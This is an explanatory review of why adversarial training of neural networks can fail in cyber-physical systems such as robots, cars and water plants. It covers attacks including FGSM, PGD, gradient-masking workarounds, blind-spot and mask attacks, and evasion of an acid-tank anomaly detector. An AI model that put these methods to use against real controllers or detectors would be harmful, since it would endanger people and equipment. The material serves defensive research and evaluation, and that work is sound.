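# Why adversarial training can fail in cyber-physical systems

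## Adversarial training and the physical systems it is meant to protect

Adversarial training trains a neural network on inputs that an attack algorithm has deliberately altered. Throughout training, the algorithm searches for small changes to the data that make the network err, and the network adjusts to them. This is meant to leave little for a real attacker to exploit with similar changes. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, then applied it to cyber-physical systems, in which software reads sensors and controls physical equipment such as cars, robots, water plants and power grids. Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term "cyber-physical systems" in 2006, according to the survey *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Cardenas, 2021).

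In a cyber-physical system, a network's outputs move physical equipment, even when they are wrong. If adversarial training makes a network harder to attack but less accurate on ordinary inputs, the network will control the equipment worse whenever there is no attack, which is most of the time. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) judged in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* that the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness on their robot tasks. Whether this holds for other systems depends on what an attacker can access, which attacks the training simulated, and what alternative the trained network is compared with.

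### One reading through the loop

In a tank of acid with a level sensor and an inlet valve, the sensor measures the height of the liquid and sends the reading to a controller. The controller uses the reading to estimate the state of the tank, compares the estimate with the level the operators want, and computes a valve command from the difference. The valve moves, the level changes, and the next reading reflects the change. *Deriving Cyber-security Requirements for Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) describes the cycle in these terms and adds that each pass from sensor to actuator has to finish within an interval set by the physics of the equipment. Engineers call this a closed loop because the controller's outputs change its next inputs.

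An attacker between the devices can alter the numbers in both directions. *Design-Time Quantification of Integrity in Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2017) writes the interference as two additions:

reading received = true reading + δʸ

command executed = command sent + δᵘ

The valve executes the altered command directly, so δᵘ affects the tank at once. The false reading δʸ acts indirectly by changing the controller's estimate, which leads the controller to issue the wrong command. This can cause damage even when the controller works as designed, because the sensors are its only source of information about the tank.

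Cardenas identifies eight points where an attack can enter: the sensor, the path from sensor to controller, the controller, the path to the actuator, the actuator, the physical process, the link to the supervisory computers, and those computers. Some of these attacks don't require breaking into software. Loud sound can disturb a drone's gyroscope, and electromagnetic interference can make a servo follow an attacker's commands. Adversarial training can help only against attacks that reach a learned model as altered input, not against an attacker who already controls an actuator such as a valve.

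Learned models are used at several points in the control loop. In the driving experiment of Lechner and colleagues, a network estimates the road's curvature from a camera image. In their robot-navigation task, a network maps a laser scan directly to one of seven movement commands. Other models monitor the loop from outside it. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) describes an anomaly detector on an acid tank. An attacker adjusts the reported flow rates until the detector classifies them as normal, and the tank may overflow without an alarm. The effect of an error depends on the model's role, since a steering network's error changes the car's movement on the next cycle, while a detector's error removes a warning and leaves the machinery running as before.

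### What the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) studied alterations too slight for people to notice in a photograph. Judging whether a model resists such inputs requires first defining which alterations count. A threat model does this by stating what the attacker knows, can change and wants.

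Researchers usually limit the change with a perturbation budget, written ε. Under the most common measure, the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may change every number in the input by up to ε. For a colour image with brightness values from 0 to 255, researchers often set ε at 8. This kind of limit suits photographs because a small shift in every pixel leaves the picture looking the same.

The assumption that an attacker can shift every input, but only by a small ε, fits a plant less well. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a review of control theory, describes a line of research in which the attacker reaches only a few sensors, because the plant is spread out and the attacker's resources are limited, but without a small ε limiting what those sensors may report. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) makes a different assumption. Its attacker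 can rewrite sensor data in transit but cannot alter the signal from controller to actuator, because the two are side by side, and a detector restricts the attacker to changes that raise no alarm. Training a network against tiny shifts in every input does not prepare it for a large false reading from one sensor.

Physical and technical rules further limit the attacker's options. Wang and colleagues point out that a forged tank level must stay below the maximum the gauge can report. They also note that an attacker can vary the flow rate of a forged network packet but must keep its protocol type for the attack to work.

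A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute exactly how the output responds to each input. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and watch the results, or build a substitute model and hope that attacks on it also work on the original. Wang and colleagues left white-box attacks out of their survey of attacks because they considered them less realistic in working plants, but included them when they surveyed defences. This is sensible, because a defence that works only when the attacker doesn't have the weights will fail if they leak.

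The demanding test is therefore an adaptive attack, which is designed against the particular defence. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) note in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that later work broke many proposed robust training methods. Control engineers have met the same problem in systems without neural networks. Plant protections generally assume that faults are independent and non-malicious, but Cardenas describes attacks that inject errors too small for the fault detector to flag and push the system into a dangerous state over a long period.

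### How the training finds its altered inputs

Standard training looks for the weights θ that make the average error on the training data small. With n examples, inputs xᵢ, correct answers yᵢ, a model f and a loss L that grows as the answer gets worse, the objective is:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ]

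The inner maximum is the attack, the most damaging change δᵢ that the budget allows for that example, and the outer minimum is the defence. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this min-max form the standard way to state the problem. The form is attractive because a small value of the objective would guarantee that no allowed change could raise the loss much. But computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical for a deep network, so training uses a search to find a damaging change that is, ideally, close to the worst.

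The cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It runs the input through the network and computes the loss against the correct answer. It then works backwards to obtain the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, one number for each pixel or sensor value, which gives the direction in which that value should move to make the answer worse. It discards the size of each number, keeps the sign, and moves every value by the full budget:

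x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

For a linear model, this single step gives the exact worst case. Such a model multiplies its inputs by weights w and adds up the results, so the attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With thousands of inputs, that sum can be large enough that even a tiny ε changes the score substantially. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why imperceptible changes defeat large networks.

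A deep network is only roughly linear near a given input, so one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. It starts from a random point within a budget ε of the original input, computes the gradient there, and moves each value a small distance α in the harmful direction. Any value that is now more than ε from the original is moved back to that limit. PGD then repeats these steps from the new point. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of α = 2 and a budget of ε = 8. After each search, they updated the weights on the altered images, and the next search attacked the updated network.

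How good is the search? Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients would not do much better. This is decent evidence about that class of attacker. It is not a proof that worse inputs do not exist, and any accuracy measured under PGD is an upper limit on the accuracy under the true worst case. (Certified training approaches from the other side and yields a mathematical bound on the error, usually at a further cost in accuracy.)

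### A toy classifier

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a linear classifier adds up eleven features and is correct when the total is positive. One strong feature has size 1, and ten weak features have size 0.2 each. The attacker can shift every feature by ε = 0.3.

With all weights equal to 1, the clean score is 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3. The attack lowers each of the eleven features by 0.3, which reduces the score by 3.3 to −0.3 and makes the answer wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a lower clean score of 1, but its score under attack is 0.7, so its answer is still correct.

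Adversarial training would move from the former classifier to the latter. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.2 to the clean score, but an attack subtracts 0.3, for a net loss of 0.1, so minimising the worst-case loss drives those weights towards zero. If the budget had been 0.1, each unit would have added a net 0.1 under attack, and the classifier would have kept the weak features.

Now let fog hide the strong feature. The equal-weight classifier still scores 2 from the weak ones. The other scores 0 and has nothing to go on. An attacker who ignores the assumed budget and shifts the strong feature alone, by 1.5, gets a similar result:

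| Condition | Equal weights | Strong feature only |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 3 | 1 |
| Training attack (each feature shifts by 0.3) | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Another attack (strong feature shifts by 1.5) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Fog (strong feature reads 0) | 2 | 0 |

Only the sign of a score matters, since doubling all the weights would double every score without changing its sign. The example is an illustration and not evidence, because with other numbers the robust classifier could have the better result in every row except the clean one.

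Tsipras and colleagues proved a result for a more careful version. In their model, a strong feature matches the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak, noisy features together predict it almost perfectly. An attacker who can change each feature by twice the average size of a weak feature can reverse what all the weak features indicate. Any classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data then has at most 19% accuracy under attack, however much training data it gets. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and is 95% accurate with or without an attack. The theorem proves that robustness reduces accuracy in this setting, but it equally proves that standard training leaves a model open to attack and that adversarial training fixes this for a loss of a few points. It does not cover natural disturbances such as fog.

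### What counts as worse

A fair comparison tests an adversarially trained model and a standard-trained model with the same design and data under the four conditions in the table. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. This figure means little without both, because a weak attack makes any model look more robust than it is. The other two conditions are attacks not used in training and distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use, such as fog when all the training images were clear.

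Mądry and colleagues supply part of such a comparison. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their standard-trained network scored 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on clean images, 95.6% under FGSM, and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack they ran. The tradeoff was worse on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. Robust accuracy there fell as the attack searched harder, from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under the seven-step PGD used in training and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD with the same perturbation limit.

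Whether the CIFAR-10 trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how often attacks happen. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 7.9 points. It raised accuracy under the twenty-step attack by at most 45.8 points, since the twin's accuracy there could not have been below zero. On those figures, average accuracy improves only if attackers alter more than about 15% of all inputs, which few operators would expect. But average accuracy is a crude guide for a machine, because an attacker picks the moment when an error does the most harm, and one missed stop sign can matter more than a thousand slightly clumsy steering corrections.

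People who say that adversarial training "fails" may mean that it gives no protection, that it protects only against the attack used in training, or that it does harm. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

The claim that adversarial training gives no protection is false in general. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues had already used it to cut a digit classifier's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size, as a control, had almost no effect. Error on clean images also fell slightly in their experiments, so adversarial training does not always reduce clean accuracy.

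There is better evidence that protection can be limited to the attack used in training, though the extent of this limit varies. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks fitted that narrow set of altered images and showed no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD gave much broader protection. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 46.8% under an attack with a different objective but the same budget, about the same as under PGD. The MNIST network was trained with ε = 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε exceeded that value. A network can also fit the training attack on its own training images too closely, so that robust accuracy on new images falls as training continues, which is called robust overfitting.

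The strongest claim is that adversarial training does harm, and only a comparison with the standard-trained twin can establish it. A low score under a new attack does not show harm if the twin scores even lower. The mildest harm is a loss of accuracy on clean inputs. The most surprising is a loss of accuracy under the same attack used in training. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) demonstrated this for attacks that remove information about the object, such as a small black mask over part of a picture, motion blur or darkness. On small subsets of CIFAR-10 with 2 × 2 masks, adversarial training produced more errors under the mask attack than standard training did. With enough data, it produced fewer.

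In their explanation, a model can fail under attack because it was already wrong on the unaltered input, or because the attacker's change to the input changes its answer. The error rate under attack is at most the sum of the rates of these two failures. Adversarial training makes the model change its answer less often, but if it raises the error rate on unaltered inputs by more than that reduction, the sum goes up.

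Clarysse and colleagues proved that this happens in a linear model with fewer examples than input dimensions, where one dimension carries the signal and the rest are noise. Let r be the distance between the two classes along the signal dimension. Training against shifts of size ε along that dimension has the same effect as reducing the distance to r − 2ε. With so few examples, some accidental pattern in the noise always separates the training data too, and the classifier relies more on that pattern as the distance along the signal shrinks. In one of their simulations, r was 12 and ε was 4.5, so the effective distance fell to 3 and the weight on the signal, relative to the noise, fell to a quarter.

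Tsipras and colleagues had reported a seemingly opposite result, that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few MNIST examples. The type of change probably accounts for the difference. Small changes to all the pixels leave a digit legible, so training on them teaches the network something true about digits, while a mask removes part of what the network needs to learn from.

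Physical attacks are often more like the mask. A sticker on a traffic sign covers part of the sign, and poor light slightly obscures everything. Robot datasets are also small; the gesture-recognition set that Lechner and colleagues used has 2,029 images. Cyber-physical systems could therefore plausibly meet both conditions for the harm that Clarysse and colleagues found. However, their proof covers only linear classifiers with noise-free labels, and their experiments used standard image collections.

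## Image classifiers that overfit to the training attack

Most of what researchers know about how adversarial training fails comes from image classifiers. These are convenient to study because everyone can download the same photographs and, unlike an attack on a water plant, an attack on a classifier takes only computing time. The best-known scores date from 2017 to 2020 and are now out of date, but researchers are still studying the failures behind them in 2026.

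An adversarially trained network can fit quirks of its training images that do not recur in new ones, which is called robust overfitting. It can also overfit to the training attack by learning to resist that particular method of finding inputs that fool it, without becoming much harder to fool in general.

### Training for too long

In standard training, going on for too long does little damage, because error on new images usually levels off or keeps falling even after the network has memorised its training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that continuing adversarial training for too long can reduce robust accuracy on new images. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured this accuracy after each epoch, or pass through the training data. At epoch 100 their schedule cut the learning rate, which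 sets how far the weights move at each update. Robust accuracy jumped to 56.8% shortly afterwards, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training. The loss on attacked training images kept falling throughout, so it did not reveal the decline.

The same thing happened on every image collection they tried. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD, with the budget on the 0 to 255 brightness scale:

| Images | Budget ε | Best during training | End of training |
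|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a network that another group had released. When they limited the overall size of the change to an image (the ℓ2 norm) instead of the change to each pixel, the network's accuracy under attack fell further, from 37.0% to 5.2%.

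Early stopping is a simple remedy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them during training, and kept the version of the network that did best on them. For a smaller network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the version that did best on the test images themselves.

Much of the apparent improvement in defences came from stopping training at a better time. TRADES, a newer training method that balances clean error against robust error, had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which people regarded as a substantial advance over PGD training. With the same network design and the same 20-step attack, Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from ordinary PGD training by stopping at the right moment. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy dropped from 55.9% to 49.4%.

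Other standard methods of reducing overfitting did worse. With penalties on large weights, the smaller network had a robust accuracy of 44.8% or 47.0% by the end of training. Blanking out random patches of the training images gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%. Larger networks reached higher robust accuracy but also lost some of it as training continued.

More data did help. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images, used a standard classifier to predict their labels, and reached 59.8% robust accuracy at the best point in training. But robust accuracy varied widely from epoch to epoch and averaged only 52.9% at the end, so the extra data helped little without early stopping.

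Even after this decline, an adversarially trained network can still resist nearly half of the attacks, while a standard-trained network would resist few. The cause of the decline is less clear. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links it to features that several classes share, such as the wheels on cars and trucks. In this explanation, the network relies on these features when it is most robust and gradually loses them afterwards. The loss of these features correlates with the decline in robustness, but the correlation doesn't establish whether one causes the other, or in which direction.

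### Training on too weak an attack

PGD takes a lot of computation because every step requires another pass through the network, so an attack with seven steps makes training several times slower. FGSM takes one step, which gives engineers with limited computing power an obvious reason to prefer it. But Mądry and colleagues had found that networks could fit FGSM examples and still have no defence against PGD, and for some years most researchers dismissed FGSM.

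In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revived FGSM training with a small change. They first shifted every pixel by a random amount within the budget. They then took the FGSM step, moving each pixel in the harmful direction, and brought any that had passed the limit back to it. The table below gives their CIFAR-10 results with ε = 8 for different step lengths. Robust accuracy is under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts. The second column is calculated from the arithmetic of the step, not measured, and ignores pixels that are already fully black or white.

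| Training attack | Average change per pixel | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random start, step ε | 1.00 ε | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random start, step ε | 0.75 ε | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random start, step 1.25 ε | 0.86 ε | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random start, step 2 ε | 1.00 ε | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Two of these networks have no resistance at all, and their clean accuracy gives no sign of it. Wong and colleagues named this sudden failure catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) plots a CIFAR-10 run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD collapses around epoch 13, just as accuracy under FGSM rises sharply on both training and new images. An engineer who tested the network only with FGSM would mistake the collapse for a large improvement.

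A network can resist one large step and still fail against several small ones. Suppose an attacker may brighten a single pixel by an amount d between 0 and 1, and the network's loss is 4d(1 − d). At d = 0 the loss is zero and the slope is positive, so FGSM takes the full step to d = 1. The loss there is also zero, so training on that example leaves the network unchanged. But an attack with steps of 0.1 climbs to d = 0.5, where the loss peaks at 1. Training that penalises the loss only at the end of the full step can produce this shape by accident, because lowering the loss at that one point is easier than lowering it everywhere.

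Real networks show signs of this before they collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few "abnormal" training examples appear first, on which the attack's step lowers the loss instead of raising it. In its experiments, a penalty on how these examples vary prevented the collapse and added very little computation.

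Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues argued that training examples have to cover the whole range of allowed changes. Without a random start, FGSM either moves a pixel by the full budget or leaves it alone, so the network never trains on anything in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, replied that the random start helps mainly by making the changes smaller. The table fits both explanations, because a step of 2ε pushes every pixel to the limit wherever it started, which removes both the variety and the reduction in size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also showed that the random start doesn't reliably prevent the collapse. Their remedy, GradAlign, encourages the network's gradients to point the same way throughout the allowed range. It would discourage the reversal in the one-pixel example,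 where the slope is +4 at one end and −4 at the other.

Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, so it doesn't require a large network. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reproduces it with another attack that computes only one gradient, which shows that the failure isn't specific to FGSM.

Researchers are still studying this collapse. *SORA* (2026) groups existing remedies into families, including added randomness and step sizes that adapt during training, and describes the collapse as more common with single-step attacks but not exclusive to them. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the failure as related to backdoors, which are hidden patterns that make a compromised network give an answer the attacker chose. On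 this view, the network has learned to recognise patterns specific to the training attack, which would explain why it does so well against FGSM and so badly against other attacks.

Checking for this overfitting takes little compute. Wong and colleagues ran a PGD attack on a small batch of training images during training and stopped when accuracy under that attack collapsed. With this change, the two networks that had failed reached 38.9% and 40.4% robust accuracy, though their clean accuracy was only about 71%. Training with PGD throughout is safer if there is time for it. With the same speed-ups, seven-step PGD training took 69 minutes and reached 50.7% robust accuracy, while the best single-step version took 12 minutes and reached 46.1%.

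Catastrophic overfitting is also the clearest example of harm from adversarial training in the image literature. Adversarial training lowered the collapsed networks' clean accuracy without making them robust. Mądry and colleagues' standard-trained network reached 95.2% on the same images, roughly ten points higher, but it had a different design, so the gap is only a rough guide to the accuracy lost.

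### Defences that hide the gradient

Catastrophic overfitting is a special case of gradient masking, in which the gradient stops pointing towards inputs that would fool the network, even though many still exist. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes it as gradient masking because the network learns to defeat the attack by making its own gradient useless.

Some defences mask the gradient by design. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of on/off values, like the marks on a thermometer. A slight change in brightness usually flips none of them, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. This gives a gradient attack no direction to follow, and the network scores well against it. But an attacker can recover a usable direction by computing the network's output with the real encoding and the gradient with a smooth approximation of it. Athalye,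 Carlini and Wagner introduced this technique in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and, according to Rice and colleagues, broke many published defences, including thermometer encoding and several kinds of image preprocessing.

According to *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the 2018 analysis found that adversarial training with PGD, the method of Mądry and colleagues, makes networks more robust and does not depend on masked gradients. The method does protect against small pixel changes, provided that the training attack was good enough.

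Small networks can be tested without an attack. Wong and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on MNIST, one with PGD and one with FGSM from a random start, and used an exact optimisation method to find the share of test images that each network classified correctly under every allowed change. At ε = 0.1 on a 0 to 1 brightness scale, the share was 96.7% for the PGD network and 96.8% for the FGSM network. Masking cannot inflate these figures, because the method proves that no allowed change would succeed. The calculation was too large to run at ε = 0.3 or on any image collection bigger than MNIST, so other evaluations have to rely on attacks.

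A tester needs attacks that fail for different reasons. Restarting PGD from several points helps if the gradient is misleading in only one place. Random search, which tries changes and keeps those that work, doesn't use gradients, so misleading ones don't affect it. If either method does much better than the attack used in training, the original robust accuracy overstated the model's robustness.

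### Test images unlike the training images

A network can be free of gradient masking and still be robust only around some inputs. Adversarial training searches for adversarial inputs near the training images, and its protection may weaken farther from those images. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks released by Mądry and colleagues, and on their own network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

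They needed a sensible measure of distance, since comparing photographs pixel by pixel says little about whether they show similar things. So they used the activations h(x) in a late layer of a network and averaged the distance from each test image x to its five nearest training images x₁, …, x₅:

D(x) = (1/5) Σᵢ ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖₂

They then attacked every test image that the network had classified correctly. On all three collections, the attack tended to succeed more often as D grew. This pattern held whether h came from an adversarially trained network or a standard one.

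Comparing the collections gives roughly the same result. Test images lay furthest from the training images in CIFAR-10, where 37.9% of attacks succeeded, against 9.7% on MNIST and 6.4% on Fashion-MNIST. But MNIST's test images were slightly closer to the training images than Fashion-MNIST's on average D, rescaled to make the collections comparable. Fashion-MNIST's were closer only on a measure of how much the training and test sets differ as a whole. Fashion-MNIST is also harder to classify than MNIST, so robustness doesn't just follow from an easy task. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only three collections, and the attacker had a budget of 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST but 0.3 on MNIST.

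The more striking experiment moved the test images. With brightness running from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white, Zhang and colleagues changed every pixel x to

x′ = αx + β

and attacked the result. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.15, white strokes stay white and the black background turns dark grey. Anyone can still read the digit, and so can the network. The authors call this a blind-spot attack, because the altered picture is a perfectly valid image in a region that the training never covered.

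There is an obvious objection. A fainter digit gives the same budget more leverage, so some of the extra successes could come from lower contrast alone. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this and also counted successes under a tighter limit, αε, which shrinks along with the contrast:

| α and β (MNIST) | Clean accuracy | Attack success within ε = 0.3 | Attack success within αε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0 (original) | 98.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
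| 0.9 and 0 | 98.3% | 75.2% | 15.2% |
| 0.9 and 0.05 | 98.5% | 93.7% | 82.5% |
| 0.7 and 0.15 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

The objection is largely right for the mildest change, where the jump to 75.2% shrinks to 15.2%, but it fails for the others. A slightly grey background removes nearly all the protection without changing clean accuracy. Perhaps the network had learned to treat any pixel within about 0.3 of black as background, which would work well for black-and-white digits but be useless for most other images. A grey background would then have used up that margin before the attack began.

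On Fashion-MNIST, setting α = 0.9 and β = 0.05 raised attack success from 6.4% to 62.6%, or to 56.0% under the tighter limit. Networks with certified training, which proves robustness for the training images, had similar blind spots.

Distance does not fully explain the loss of robustness. Zhang and colleagues found that D barely changed for the altered images, even though robustness collapsed. A monitor therefore could not use D to reject such images. The result also suggests that D misses whatever reduced robustness, and that "far from the training data" is at best a loose description of the problem.

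They concluded that adversarial training cannot scale to complicated images, because no practical amount of data would cover every gap. Results from Rice and colleagues give some idea of how much data even a partial improvement takes. Adding 500,000 images, ten times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, gained about six and a half points over the best version trained without them.

For a machine with a camera, the blind spot is more worrying than the slow decline from overlong training. Dusk, a dirty lens or an automatic exposure setting can change brightness and contrast without an attacker. An operator who checked that the network still recognised objects at dusk would find nothing wrong, because the loss of protection appears only under attack. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their networks with equivalent networks given standard training, so their result shows that protection was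 lost, not that adversarial training left the networks worse off than standard training would have.

### Small data sets and attacks that hide the object

Clarysse and colleagues made that comparison. They call masks, motion blur and bad lighting directed attacks because these concentrate on the part of the input that identifies the object but leave the object recognisable. They derive an exact formula for the harm in a linear model where a distance r separates the two classes along the signal dimension.

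The attacker can shift inputs along that dimension by ε_test, and training simulated shifts of ε_train. As long as both are below r/2, the error under attack is

Φ( −(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test) / c )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c grows with the noise and with the number of dimensions per example. The two budgets enter the formula in exactly the same way. Preparing for a shift costs the classifier as much as suffering one.

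With r = 12, ε_test = 4, noise of standard deviation 1, 1,000 dimensions and 50 examples, c is roughly 4.4. Standard training then has an error under attack of about 0.3%, compared with about 25% for adversarial training with ε_train = 4.5. More examples make c smaller and reduce both errors, but standard training still has the lower error as long as there are fewer examples than dimensions. The theorem does not cover the opposite result, which appears in experiments with real images.

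Clarysse and colleagues looked for this effect in Waterbirds, a dataset they built by pasting birds cut from photographs onto random backgrounds of forest or water. A network pretrained on ImageNet had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The lighting attack could brighten or darken the bird, but not the background, by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers tried 65 brightness levels on each test image, which is close to an exhaustive search, so gradient masking cannot explain the result.

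Under the lighting attack, adversarial training produced more errors than standard training when there were fewer than about 200 training images, and fewer errors when there were more. Two other network designs showed the same pattern. Under Clarysse and colleagues' motion-blur attack, adversarial training hurt with 20 images and helped with 50. Even with the smallest training sets, the standard networks had under 10% error on unaltered images.

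Early stopping works well against robust overfitting, but here it only narrowed the gap between adversarial and standard training. With 20 images and early stopping for both networks, error under the lighting attack was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after standard training.

Clarysse and colleagues found that a stronger training attack made networks less robust, the opposite of the lesson from catastrophic overfitting. In their experiment on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the training attack placed a small black mask on each image. The more positions the attack searched, the better it covered the informative part of the image, and the more errors the trained network made under the mask attack.

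In their hand-gesture experiment, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish a pointing finger from an L-shaped hand, using 300 near-infrared images of ten people, and tested it on 200 images of ten others. Error on images partly covered by a square mask rose with the size of the mask used in training. Because the classifier was linear, they could display its weights as a picture. They found more of the weight on the background after adversarial training, because the mask had hidden part of the hand and the classifier had fitted incidental features of the background.

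When Clarysse and colleagues trained and tested on the usual tiny changes spread over all the pixels, using a standard suite of strong attacks, adversarial training improved robust accuracy instead of harming it, even with very few Waterbirds images. Under an ℓ∞ budget of only 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, the standard network misclassified every attacked image.

The finding applies only when training data is scarce, which is not the case for many vision systems. But someone training a detector for a rare fault may have no more than 20 or 200 images. Clarysse and colleagues suggest that anyone with so little data should avoid training on attacks that remove information about the object, even if those are the attacks they expect. This is a hypothesis that Clarysse and colleagues did not test.

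### Attacks borrowed from another network

In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) ran about 130,000 evaluations to test whether adversarial training is worth using against attackers who prepare their altered images on a substitute network.

The researchers set three tasks, such as telling bicycles from motorbikes, and collected images for each from two search engines. For each task, they trained 24 substitute networks for preparing attacks, one for every combination of search engine, three network designs and four balances between the classes. They then trained ten target networks for each of the same 24 combinations, one on clean images and nine with various altered images added. Seven attacks used knowledge of the substitute, and six were plain image operations such as blur, random noise or a black box over part of the picture.

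To score a defence they compared the attack's success rate S on the clean-trained network and on the hardened one:

mitigation = (S_clean-trained − S_hardened) / S_clean-trained

A value of 100% means the hardened network stopped every attack that had worked before, and a negative value means it was easier to fool than its twin. Mitigation was negative in 20.53% of the evaluations, averaging −35.9% in those cases.

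Adversarial training failed in one case in five, but the measure exaggerates small differences when an attack's original success rate is low. An attack whose success rises from 4% to 6% scores −50%, while one that rises from 90% to 93% scores about −3%. Attacks that originally succeeded less than 20% of the time accounted for 72.5% of the failures. Adversarial training rarely backfired against attacks that posed a serious threat. Those that originally succeeded more than 80% of the time accounted for 1.4% of the failures, with an average loss of under 3%.

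Marchiori and colleagues also report that failures were concentrated where the substitute and target differed, but their figures only partly support this. Pairs that differed in data source, design and class balance made up a quarter of all pairings and produced 28.7% of the failures, so they did only slightly worse than average. The contrast is clearer for pairs that matched in all three respects, which made up about 4% of pairings and produced 1.6% of the failures.

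Marchiori and colleagues found that the best defence depended on the strength of the attack. Their "adaptive training" generated new altered images during training and gradually increased the budget. It worked best against strong attacks and removed up to 96.7% of the attack's success on the bicycle task, but its failures were also the worst, with an average mitigation of −52.6%. Training on a mixture of blur, noise and similar operations gave smaller but steadier gains against weak attacks and did poorly against strong ones.

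Two features of the design make these results a limited test of adversarial training at its best. Altered images made up only a fifth of the training data, and most of the methods prepared them in advance instead of searching again as the network changed, so this was a mild version of the min-max training that Mądry and colleagues proposed. The attacks were also mild, because Marchiori and colleagues prepared all seven knowledge-based attacks on substitute models without adversarial training, even in the case they label white-box. An attacker who suspected that the target had been adversarially trained could adversarially train the substitute too, and might do considerably better.

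## A mobile robot and a simulated car trained on perturbed sensor data

A robot's mistakes, unlike an image classifier's, change what its sensors pick up next. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) studied how the accuracy lost to adversarial training shows up when networks control a machine. The conclusion stated in their title rests on only one four-wheeled robot and seven test scenarios for each of its two networks.

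### A robot that follows its operator

The robot follows a person at a distance of about one metre. It has a colour camera and a LiDAR rangefinder, which uses a laser to measure the distance to the nearest object in each of 541 directions. One network classifies the operator's gestures in the camera image as "enable", "disable" or "idle", which switch the robot on, switch it off or leave it as it is. While the robot is on, a second network turns each LiDAR scan into one of seven commands: stay, or drive forward or backward, either straight, to the left or to the right.

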